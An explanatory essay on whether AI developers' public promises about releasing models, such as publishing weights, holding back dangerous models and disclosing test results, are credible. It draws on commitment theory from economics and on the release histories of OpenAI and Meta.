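# How credible are AI developers' commitments about releasing their models?

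## What is a release commitment, and what would make one credible?

A release commitment is a public statement by an AI developer about whether, when, how or on what conditions it will make a model available. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and most of their competitors have made such statements. They include promises to give a model away, to hold a model back until it is safe enough, and to publish test results at launch. Companies can usually rewrite their commitments, few of which are contracts. People still plan around them, and whether that is wise depends on exactly what the company promised and what it would give up by keeping the promise.

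### What it means to release a model

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Releasing a model can mean either letting people use it on the developer's machines or giving them the file.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, only the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. The next three are staged release, hosted access through a website or app, and access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. At the fifth level, anyone can download the weights, and at the sixth, the developer also publishes the training data and code.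 A developer can restrict access to chosen users at several of these levels. In April 2026, for example, Meta offered its new model Muse Spark through an API only to selected partners, in a "private preview" (Fortune, 2026).

In a staged release, a developer moves a model through the other levels over time. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Staged releases do not always go as planned. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

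The word "open" is also ambiguous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, most models called open source are only open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights but the developer keeps the training code and data. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into seven components, including data, source code, weights and the standing instructions that steer a chatbot. A company can open or close each component to a different degree, so a promise to release an "open" model, with no further detail, leaves most of those choices to the company.

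### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that hosts its own model can still update the safety filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke access, or shut the whole system down after launch, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Once other people have the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the files they host, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. A host can also correct a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

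The size of the largest models limits the spread somewhat. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that running and retraining such models takes enough computing power and skill to confine the risk of misuse mostly to well-resourced actors. The barrier to running a model, at least, is falling. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop Apple computers (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

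Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A company that promised openness and has delayed can therefore still keep its word, but one that promised to hold a model back and then published the weights cannot undo the release. If it had only launched a hosted product, it could take the product down. People who have already downloaded a model need the developer's promise only for future models.

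### Three kinds of promise

An openness promise is a commitment to publish weights, code or research. For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon".

A restraint promise is a commitment not to train or release a model unless stated conditions are met. Many developers make this promise in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The research organisation METR collected twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In its framework, Microsoft promises that if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can.

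A disclosure promise is a commitment to publish information, such as test results, when a model comes out. Developers usually publish it in a system card, also called a model card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Amazon, for example, promises in its framework that "in connection with the launch of a frontier AI model", it will publish information about the model's safety and security evaluation.

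One company can make all three, and they can conflict. Meta has championed open models, but the framework that METR excerpted also has a "Do not release" rule for any model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If a company has such a rule, its promise of openness is a promise to publish unless the tests come out badly. That is a sensible promise, but outsiders need to know who runs the tests and who reads the results. Zuckerberg's essay partly answers this by giving Meta's independent directors the job of approving the safety criteria and reviewing whether each release meets them.

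### From forecast to contract

Statements about future releases differ in how much they commit the developer. A forecast describes what the speaker thinks will happen, and an aspiration describes what the speaker would like to happen. A policy is a rule that the developer follows for now and may change. A promise gives other people grounds for complaint if the developer does something else, and a contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Most of the statements discussed here fall somewhere between aspiration and promise, and where they fall often depends on a verb or two.

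The developer xAI, which had set a pass mark on one test of dangerous biology and chemistry questions, wrote in its framework, "We plan to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks." This sentence reports an intention. It was true if xAI had such a plan on the day of writing, and it stays true even if xAI dropped the plan a week later. It would be an aspiration if it said "hope to", and a promise that xAI could break if it said "will" and gave a date. Meta used "We expect to" in its own framework about future updates, which is weaker than it sounds because it treats the company's own conduct as something to predict.

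Meta's statements on open weights moved along this scale within a few months in 2026. In April the company said only that it hoped to open-source future versions of Muse Spark. The August essay says "will", which makes it a promise, but it also says "some" and "soon", so very little could count as breaking it. On the same day, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta made a promise that outsiders could check, saying it would open the weights for a version of one named model, Muse Spark 1.2, "in coming weeks". The weights came out on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, and the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it was the same model.

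Meta kept its promise to release the weights, if nine weeks is a fair reading of "coming weeks", but it is less clear whether the release was "open source". Meta published the model under its own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers, though not all, use it for free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives restrictive licence conditions as one reason why Meta's earlier Llama models typically do not count as open source. The October announcement also contained a new promise, with the same weak word, that a full evaluation report would be available "soon".

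### Breach, revision and promises too vague to break

A developer breaches a commitment if it acts against the text while the text is still in force, and revises the commitment if it changes the text. Suppose a developer's policy rules out releasing a model before outside testers have examined it. Releasing the model without that testing would be a breach. If the developer instead deletes the rule on Monday and releases the untested model on Tuesday, it has not breached the policy, but anyone who was counting on the testing is in the same position as if it had.

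A developer can revise a commitment in good faith, because the science of testing models is young and some early rules will turn out to be useless or too strict. Developers have acknowledged this from the start. All twelve frameworks in METR's collection provide for updates, whereas nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Microsoft states that advances in evaluation may add requirements or "remove the need for existing requirements". Magic, a small developer of coding models, reserves the right to raise its danger threshold if evidence emerges that more capable models are safe.

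Release commitments differ in how hard they are to revise and how visible revisions are. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. Anthropic also promised to publish the new text before it took effect, so revising the policy without notice would have been a breach. At Microsoft, one executive reviews changes, and the company publishes them "where appropriate". The passage on updates that METR quotes from Meta's framework gives no procedure. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

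This distinction doesn't matter for some commitments, because no conduct would clearly violate them. xAI lists steps that it "may" take if it learns of an imminent catastrophe, including shutting a system down, so it could take none of them without breaking its commitment. Discretion can also weaken firmer commitments. OpenAI's framework requires the company to hold back models with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks". Outsiders could still recognise a flagrant violation, but in a close case they could hardly show that OpenAI had broken its word, because OpenAI itself judges whether the risks are low enough.

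### Who relies on these promises

Developers who build on open weights have the most practical stake in release commitments. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a small firm or a university starts from weights that someone else has published. It might adapt them to a minority language, or use them to draft medical notes without sending patients' data to another company. The developer can keep those weights indefinitely, but if the supplier stops publishing new ones, the developer's product will depend on an ageing model while competitors adopt newer ones, and the developer may have to rebuild it on a different model.

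Customers of hosted models rely more on disclosure because they cannot inspect the model and must judge it partly by what the developer publishes. Employees may choose an employer for its stated principles, and are well placed to notice a breach. Donors are more exposed because they pay before the developer has to do what it promised. Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI in its early years, sued it in 2024. According to Nobel and colleagues, he accused it of breaking a promise to put the public before profits.

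Governments rely on release commitments when they accept them in place of rules, or while they decide what the rules should be. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Openness can also change a company's legal duties, because the European Union's AI Act is more lenient towards models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. A government that has delayed legislation because of a promise cannot get the time back if the promise fails. The general public cannot get it back either, and it has the most to lose from a dangerous release and usually no dealings with the developer.

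### When keeping a promise costs something

A release commitment is credible if others have reason to expect the developer to keep it even when breaking it would benefit the developer. Sincerity is not enough, and neither is a record of kept promises if the developer has not yet stood to gain by breaking one.

A kept promise is evidence that a developer is reliable only if an unreliable developer might have broken it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all developers always keep their promises. The other half always keep them when they have little to lose by it, but only one time in five when they have a lot to lose. After a developer has kept ten promises with little to lose, the chance that it is the reliable kind is still 50 per cent, because both kinds would have kept all ten. If it then keeps one when it has a lot to lose, the chance rises to about 83 per cent.

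A developer that keeps a promise of restraint mostly loses time. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that in this industry "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", and a developer that holds back a finished model for two months gives up roughly that advantage. Most restraint promises require no sacrifice until a model crosses the threshold that triggers them. A promise of openness becomes hard to keep when the developer would gain more from selling access to a model than from giving its weights away. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private and sell access. A promise to disclose results is easy to keep when the results are flattering.

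A precisely worded promise can still be easy to keep. xAI's framework makes deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model and the test could check this, which is more than most frameworks allow. But a model that was dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 would pass, so unless xAI's models score close to that limit, compliance shows little about what the company would give up for safety.

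Exceptions deserve the same scrutiny. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but according to Fortune (2025), he also said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to open-source a model after a significant change in AI capabilities. This exception may well have been prudent, but it also covered the most capable future models, which would cost Meta the most to give away.

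## Why can a sincere promise about release fail when the time comes?

A developer can make a promise sincerely and still gain by breaking it later, because much of the benefit of a promise arrives before the developer has to do anything. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in governments that borrow money, levy taxes or fix exchange rates. Their theory fits AI companies imperfectly, but it explains fairly precisely when a promise is likely to hold.

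### The best plan changes once people have relied on it

Governments often find that the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out, even when nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic account, uses patents as one example. A government that promises patents gets more inventions. Once an invention exists, though, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would refuse the patent. Inventors who expected this would put less effort into inventing.

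A sincere promise about release can fail because the developer may get much of the benefit before it has to keep the promise. If a developer announces that it will publish the weights of its future models, other companies may build products on its current ones, find faults in them and write software that makes them cheaper to run. By the time the next model is ready, the developer already has the benefit of that work, and it would keep much of it even if it sold access to the new model instead of publishing the weights. If a developer promises to withhold models that meet certain conditions, a cautious researcher may join the company, or a legislature may put off regulation, years before any model meets those conditions.

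Let x₁ be what outsiders do in the first period, and π₂ the decision that the government or developer makes in the second. When the government or developer plans π₂, it should consider both the decision's effects in the second period and how outsiders' expectations of it affect x₁. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so the effect on x₁ no longer counts and a different decision may look best. The planned decision and the one that looks best later are sure to match only if expectations of π₂ didn't affect x₁, or if x₁ didn't affect the result.

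Outsiders can usually foresee some of a developer's reasons for breaking its promise. In the inflation model that Kydland and Prescott use, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expect. A government that decides afresh each year is always tempted to push inflation above expectations. People come to expect this, and the country ends up with high inflation and no reduction in unemployment. Similarly, a developer that everyone expects to close its models as soon as doing so is in its interest will struggle to get anyone to build on them. It would do better if it could bind itself to keeping them open.

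The policymaker in the model wants what the public wants and considers the whole future, so this result doesn't depend on bad faith or short-sightedness. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even when all households have identical tastes. A company has the same problem and also an ordinary conflict of interest, because what is good for its shareholders may be bad for the people who relied on it.

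### Wanting to keep a promise and having to keep it

North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* summarises a distinction the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle drew in 1991 between two ways a commitment can be credible. A commitment has motivational credibility if the person who made it will still want to honour it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if that person will have no choice, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

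If a developer earns its money from advertising and gives models away to weaken competitors that sell them, its promise of openness has motivational credibility while that remains its business. If it starts selling models itself, it loses that motive to keep the promise. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, objects that a plan everybody wants to follow anyway is not a commitment, since nobody needs to give anything up to make it work. That is a fair point about the word, but people who rely on a developer still need to know whether its promise depends on its present interests or on something that would hold if those interests changed.

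Someone who expects to lose the motive to keep a promise can sometimes create a new one. The standard source on how to do this is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Simply saying "not a dollar more" is unconvincing, because the seller knows that the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller can believe that the buyer would refuse to pay it.

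A company benefits from being open to lawsuits for the same reason. Schelling writes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because nobody would lend to a firm that could ignore its debts. Schelling also points out that such devices can be undone, since the seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. A penalty therefore binds the promiser only to the extent that whoever holds it is unwilling to waive it.

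Sánchez-Cuenca sorts all these devices into two groups, those that remove an option and those that attach a cost to it. A developer can remove the option of keeping a particular model closed by publishing its weights today, but it cannot do this for a model it has not yet trained. The option is even harder to remove when the promise is not to release, because a developer can always release a finished model unless it deletes the file. Most release commitments therefore depend on attaching a cost to breaking them.

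A company can also escape a commitment by changing the rule. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes between a rule that limits what its maker may do and a commitment not to change that rule. In 1985, the US Congress passed a law to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress exempted some crucial programmes and rewrote the schedule in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion. A developer that can amend its own safety framework is in a similar position. Anthropic, for example, has removed a promise to pause from its policy.

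### How much a reputation can protect

People may trust a developer less after it breaks its word. How much this deters the developer depends on four quantities. G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and V is the yearly value to the developer of being believed. The weight it gives to next year relative to this year is d, which is between 0 and 1. The share of that trust it would lose is s, which ranges from 0 if nobody minds the breach to 1 if nobody ever believes it again.

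If the developer breaks the promise, it loses s·V in every later year. From today's standpoint, next year's loss counts for s·d·V, the following year's for s·d²·V, and so on. The whole series adds up to s·d·V/(1−d), so a developer that looks only to its own interests will keep the promise if

G ≤ s·d·V/(1−d)

The right-hand side is the largest gain the developer will forgo to protect its reputation. The table shows this limit for illustrative numbers, which do not describe any real company.

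| Case | V | d | s | Largest gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developer, strict audience | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 90 |
| Patient developer, forgiving audience | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27 |
| Impatient developer, strict audience | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 15 |
| Impatient developer, forgiving audience | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

In the second row, the developer is as patient as before, but its customers, staff and regulators forgive most of the breach or never hear of it. Schelling stresses that a person can stake a reputation on a promise only if others can see both the promise and whether it was kept. If a breach has only a 50% chance of being discovered, s falls by half. A promise to do something "as much as possible" is also weak, because nobody can tell whether it was kept.

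The audience for a promise also matters. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003), a study of central banks, compares the general public with small groups of experts. Voters can throw a government out, but they notice only simple events such as a devaluation. Experts follow the details and can tell a good excuse from a bad one, but they are too few to do the government much harm. The audience for safety frameworks is mostly experts. A researcher who reads every amendment will notice when a developer weakens a test, but the developer may lose no customers over it, so s could be low even if every expert is angry.

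The third row of the table has the same strict audience, but the developer gives next year much less weight (d = 0.6). This could happen if the developer values money next year at 90 per cent of money now and thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that the race to build advanced AI will end, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If it expects to win the race, it may not need anyone's trust afterwards, and if it expects to lose, it may have no business left that a good reputation could help. The limit drops from 90 to 15 even though the developer's character and audience haven't changed.

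*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains that early modern rulers had good reason to repay their debts, because they would want to borrow again. But when a war threatened the regime's survival, future loans mattered much less than the money at hand, and rulers have a long history of defaulting under the strain of major wars. This should worry anyone who relies on a release commitment from a developer that describes its competition as a fight for survival.

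The formula treats the gain from breaking a promise as a one-time gain. This is reasonable for a developer that skips a two-month delay, but one that stops publishing weights and sells access instead may earn more every year. If the yearly gain is g, its total value today is g/(1−d), and substituting this for G changes the condition to g ≤ s·d·V. With V = 10, d = 0.9 and s = 1, the developer will give up at most 9 a year to keep its promise. Patience hardly helps, because a patient developer also gives more weight to the future profits of breaking the promise. Even a very patient developer will close its models if the extra income from selling access is more each year than the trust is worth.

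### Why the hard test tends to come late

Developers tend to promise releases when they would gain little from withholding their models. An early model may have few paying customers, so publishing its weights costs little and attracts researchers and outside developers. As models improve, customers will pay more for access, so keeping the promise costs the developer more with each generation.

A developer that promises to withhold dangerous models tends to be tempted to break that promise just when it first applies, because the first model dangerous enough to trigger it is also likely to be the most valuable one the developer has ever had. The temptation to break a promise to disclose results can come at any time, because disclosure hurts the developer more when the results are bad, and any model can produce bad results.

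Suppose, again with invented numbers, that G starts at 5 and doubles every year, and that developers apply the reputation condition again each year. A developer with a limit of 90 keeps its promise for five years and breaks it in the sixth, when G reaches 160. One with a limit of 27 keeps its promise for three years, and one with a limit of 15 for two. All three have identical records for the first two years.

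The value of being believed could rise too. If V doubled every year along with G, the developer that kept its promise in the first year would go on keeping it. Trust may gain value as fast as the models do if the developer's customers are hospitals or governments. This is less likely once the developer has already received the benefits of its promise, for example after a legislature has dropped a bill.

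Outsiders who foresaw the whole path of G would stop believing the promise much earlier. They would not believe it for the sixth year, so the developer would have no trust left to protect in the fifth and would break the promise then. Outsiders would expect this too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so nobody would believe the promise even in the first. In practice nobody knows the path so precisely, which is partly why promises are believable for a while.

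### Institutions and hostages

If reputation is too weak, someone has to add another reason to keep the promise or remove the reason to break it. North and Weingast describe how England did both. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and insisted that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown did not repay them until 1628.

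After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it, and faced a real threat of removal if it ignored these limits. In return, Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue, so the king had less need to seize money. From 1694 many loans also went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop paying out if the government had stopped paying interest. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s, even though it was borrowing far more.

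These figures fit the theory well, though they come from one country at a time when much else was changing. North and Weingast accept that the economy contributed to the rise in borrowing, but argue that it cannot explain why the rise was so sudden. Their history also shows why it matters who holds a veto. Parliament represented wealthy people, who stood to lose if the Crown defaulted. A veto held by courtiers who lived off the king's spending would have protected lenders much less.

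A private company can back its promise with a hostage, which is anything of value that it loses if it breaks the promise, such as a deposit. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied this old diplomatic term to trade between firms. If the hostage is worth H to the developer, the most the developer will forgo to keep its promise rises to s·d·V/(1−d) + H. The impatient developer with a limit of 15 would forgo 40 to keep its promise if it also stood to lose a hostage worth at least 25. If there were only an even chance that anyone would collect the hostage, it would have to be worth at least 50.

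The best hostage matters a lot to the promiser and is of little use to whoever holds it. A competitor who could keep a developer's deposit would have an incentive to claim a breach that hadn't happened. The holder also has to be hard to bargain with, because of the weakness in Schelling's bet. If one foundation holds the deposit and depends on the developer for grants, the developer can probably persuade it to return the money.

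### A costly act may bind nobody

A developer can also try to prove its good intentions by doing something expensive, known as a costly signal. This works if a developer that intends to break its promise would find the act too expensive to copy. With V = 10 and d = 0.9 as before, being believed permanently is worth 100, counting the present year, while being believed for two years and then exposed is worth 19. If people will believe only a developer that has spent 50 on outside safety tests, the sincere developer will pay and the insincere one will not, provided that the insincere one would gain only the 19 from being believed.

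Such signals matter because outsiders cannot see a developer's intentions. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2006) argues that voters who cannot tell a well-motivated president from a bad one will withhold powers they would have liked to grant. Similarly, a well-intentioned developer may face tighter rules than it deserves because a less scrupulous competitor publishes the same commitments.

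But a costly act shows what the developer intends at the time, and does not by itself change what it will gain by breaking its promise later. The 50 that it spent on tests is gone either way, so if G rises above the limit next year, a sincere developer will face the same temptation as any other. A deposit of 50 that the developer forfeits only if it breaks the promise does change the later choice. It is also cheaper for a sincere developer, which expects to get the money back, but somebody has to hold the deposit and decide whether there was a breach.

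One disadvantage of strict rules is that people learn little about someone who had no choice. Cowen et al. (2000) argue that leaving officials some discretion reveals what they are like, and so can make policy more predictable in the long run. If a statute requires a developer to publish its test results, outsiders get the results but learn nothing about what the developer would do without the statute. Strict rules are still better for dangerous releases, because outsiders would learn too late that a developer had misused its discretion. Discretion over smaller matters, such as the timing of a report, is a less risky way to learn how a developer behaves.

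### When a developer should be able to change its mind

Nobody can write a promise that covers every situation in which keeping it would be a mistake. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. A central bank that has promised 2 per cent inflation should probably not hold to that target during a war or a run on the banks, and a developer that has promised to publish its next model should not publish it if tests show it would help someone start an epidemic.

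Lohmann's 1992 work on central banks offers one solution, which the 2003 article restates. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though doing so would damage it politically. In ordinary times the damage would outweigh the benefit, so the banker follows the strict policy. In an emergency the government would accept the damage, and the banker, who knows this, relaxes the policy just enough to avoid dismissal.

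The idea fits a company less well. In the model, the government wants to override the banker when the economy badly needs it, so a large gain to the government is roughly a large gain to the public. For an AI developer, G is mostly private profit. If the developer could escape a promise by paying 100, it would stay bound in an ordinary year and escape when the gain was 200, whether because of a national emergency or an unusually good product. Because a fixed price allows escape in both cases, an escape clause for a developer also needs stated grounds and someone else to judge whether they are met.

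Lohmann's account of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, shows how a commitment can be both strict and flexible when its audience is a good judge of the reasons for breaking it. The bank announced a money supply target each year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to a small audience of specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. In the terms used above, s was close to zero for a justified miss and could still have been high for an unjustified one. A developer can't get this combination from an audience that forgives everything or from one that treats every change as a betrayal.

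A developer is right to revise a promise when it has learned something that defeats the promise's purpose. Suppose it has promised to hold back any model that passes a certain score on a biology test, and researchers then show that models pass because they have memorized published answers. Replacing the test serves the people who relied on the promise. Suppose instead that the test is sound, a finished model has failed the developer's safety criteria, and a competitor launched a similar product last week. Keeping the promise is now harder, but the promise was meant for this situation. A developer that thinks a pause would be pointless unless others paused too can say so when it makes the promise. If it adds that condition after the bad result, it deserves much less sympathy. One way to judge an exception is to ask whether the people who relied on the promise would have accepted it if the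 developer had proposed it at the start.

Because nobody can recall published weights, it makes sense for a promise to release a model to be fairly easy to suspend for a limited time, and for a promise to withhold one to be much harder to get out of.

Suppose a developer promises to publish the weights of each flagship model within six months of launch. A good escape clause might let it delay publication for 90 days if two named outside laboratories find that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Each further delay would require a new finding. The developer would have to publish the finding, apart from hazardous details, before the deadline passes, and give outside developers a subsidised hosted version in the meantime.

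The developer can use the exception only for reasons that other people can check, and its own profits are not among them. People who gain nothing from the delay decide whether the exception applies. It expires automatically, and the developer must pay to use it, with part of the payment going to those who had planned around the release. Schelling warns that any loophole an outsider can see weakens a commitment, and this one weakens the promise slightly. But it is narrow, and without it the promise would probably fail in the first real emergency, with no agreed procedure for what happened next. Lohmann makes a similar point with the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, which means a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives.

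### Where the theory fits companies badly

The reputation condition assumes that a single promiser receives the gain from a breach and suffers the loss of trust. In a company, the gain and the loss often fall to different people. The sales department gets the revenue from keeping a model closed, while recruiters have to explain to candidates why the company no longer publishes its work. The chief executive may be patient while the investors want their money back soon. The company's decision depends on who wins the argument, and no single value of d or V describes that.

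Changes of leadership make the problem worse. A founder who breaks a public promise risks their own reputation, but a successor can blame the founder and set a new policy. Kydland and Prescott trace time inconsistency to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected people's earlier decisions. A new chief executive has even less reason to consider this than the one who made the promise.

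A divided company can also keep a promise that a single decision-maker would break. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the leaders could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. A developer is in a similar position if its best researchers would resign over a reckless release. Its leaders may privately want to go ahead, but everyone can see that they would lose those researchers if they did. This works only while the researchers are hard to replace and willing to leave.

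Companies should find it easier to commit themselves than kings did. No court stood above the Crown, so England had to rearrange its government before lenders felt safe, whereas a company can sign a contract and let an existing court enforce it. Most developers' release commitments are weaker than that, perhaps for an innocent reason. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the consequences of breaking a strong commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid making one. A developer that is honestly unsure what its next model will be able to do has the same worry. Outsiders can ask it which situations might lead it to break a commitment, and whether an escape clause would cover them.

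## What happened to promises of openness at OpenAI, Meta and other developers?

OpenAI started out by promising to share its work and now sells access to its best models. Meta published its models' weights for years, withheld those of its flagship model in April 2026, and published the weights of a later version in October. Both companies said early on that they might become less open, so the common criticism that they broke their promises is only partly fair. But the warnings were much less prominent than the promises, and OpenAI's first was in a private email.

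### A founding promise and a private exception

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", whether as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. An employer can encourage its staff to publish and still stop them when it matters, so the promise about publishing was weak. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from the same month, was even more cautious and committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

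Sam Altman, another founder, was less careful. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy published on the day of the launch, he said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. This promise had no exceptions, and it is the strongest basis for the claim that OpenAI went back on its word. But a remark in an interview is weak evidence of a commitment when OpenAI committed to less in its own documents.

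Three weeks later the founders were discussing an exception. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that if an AI system could improve very suddenly, and if a safe one is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever emailed Altman, Brockman and Elon Musk to say that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to building such a system, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever thought that "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science.

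OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it, to show that he had known of the plan. The email does show this, but a researcher who joined in 2016 because of the announcement had no way of knowing that the founders expected to publish less later.

Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". This is almost a textbook case of time inconsistency, except that OpenAI's founders expected the change. Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was safety, and there is no sign in the email of a plan to profit from secrecy.

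### The Charter's warning

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing most of its research, but warned that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards instead.

In April 2018, OpenAI revised its 2015 promise in a fairly considerate way. It announced the change publicly and gave a reason, ten months before it first withheld a major model. Anyone who joined or gave money after the announcement had fair notice.

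OpenAI set no threshold for the concerns that would justify secrecy and named nobody else to judge them, so it could invoke the clause whenever it liked. The clause also mentions only safety and security, so withholding research to earn money or stay ahead of competitors would need another justification, which OpenAI gave in June 2020.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

OpenAI first withheld a major model, GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. The language model could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It therefore published only the smallest version, called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy publicly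 in six months.

The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters. OpenAI followed it with one of 355 million in May, one of 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. Between these releases, it gave outside researchers access to the larger versions so they could study possible misuse.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI explained in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and had built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, though it considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

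By then, withholding the full GPT-2 model achieved less than it had in February, because two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published their own model of the same size in August. Withholding weights cannot stop others from training a similar model, and for GPT-2 the delay before someone published one was about six months.

OpenAI kept its promise about GPT-2. It discussed its release strategy when it said it would, and it published the full model, which it had never promised to do. The episode is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave under pressure, because the company had no product based on GPT-2 and gave up no sales by publishing it.

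### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 was different because OpenAI meant to sell it. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI announced that outsiders could use the model through an API, and that it would not publish the weights. In *OpenAI API* (2020) it gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused a hosted model.

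OpenAI had described concerns like the last of these in the Charter, but not the one about money. It had set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July, so by 2020 it had commercial reasons for secrecy that it had lacked when it wrote the clause. It was at least frank about this, putting money first in its list.

OpenAI was still publishing its research in 2020. That year's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its design and the mix of text used to train it. A well-funded laboratory could learn a lot from these details without having the weights.

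With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing this information too. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge's James Vincent that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, but that this would change. He also said "We were wrong" about the company's earlier openness.

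According to its chief scientist, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 mainly for a reason that the Charter does not mention. The Charter's publication clause only records what OpenAI expected to do, so OpenAI did not breach its wording. But someone who read the clause in 2018 would have learned that OpenAI might withhold dangerous research, and would have had no reason to think that it would keep ordinary engineering details from its competitors.

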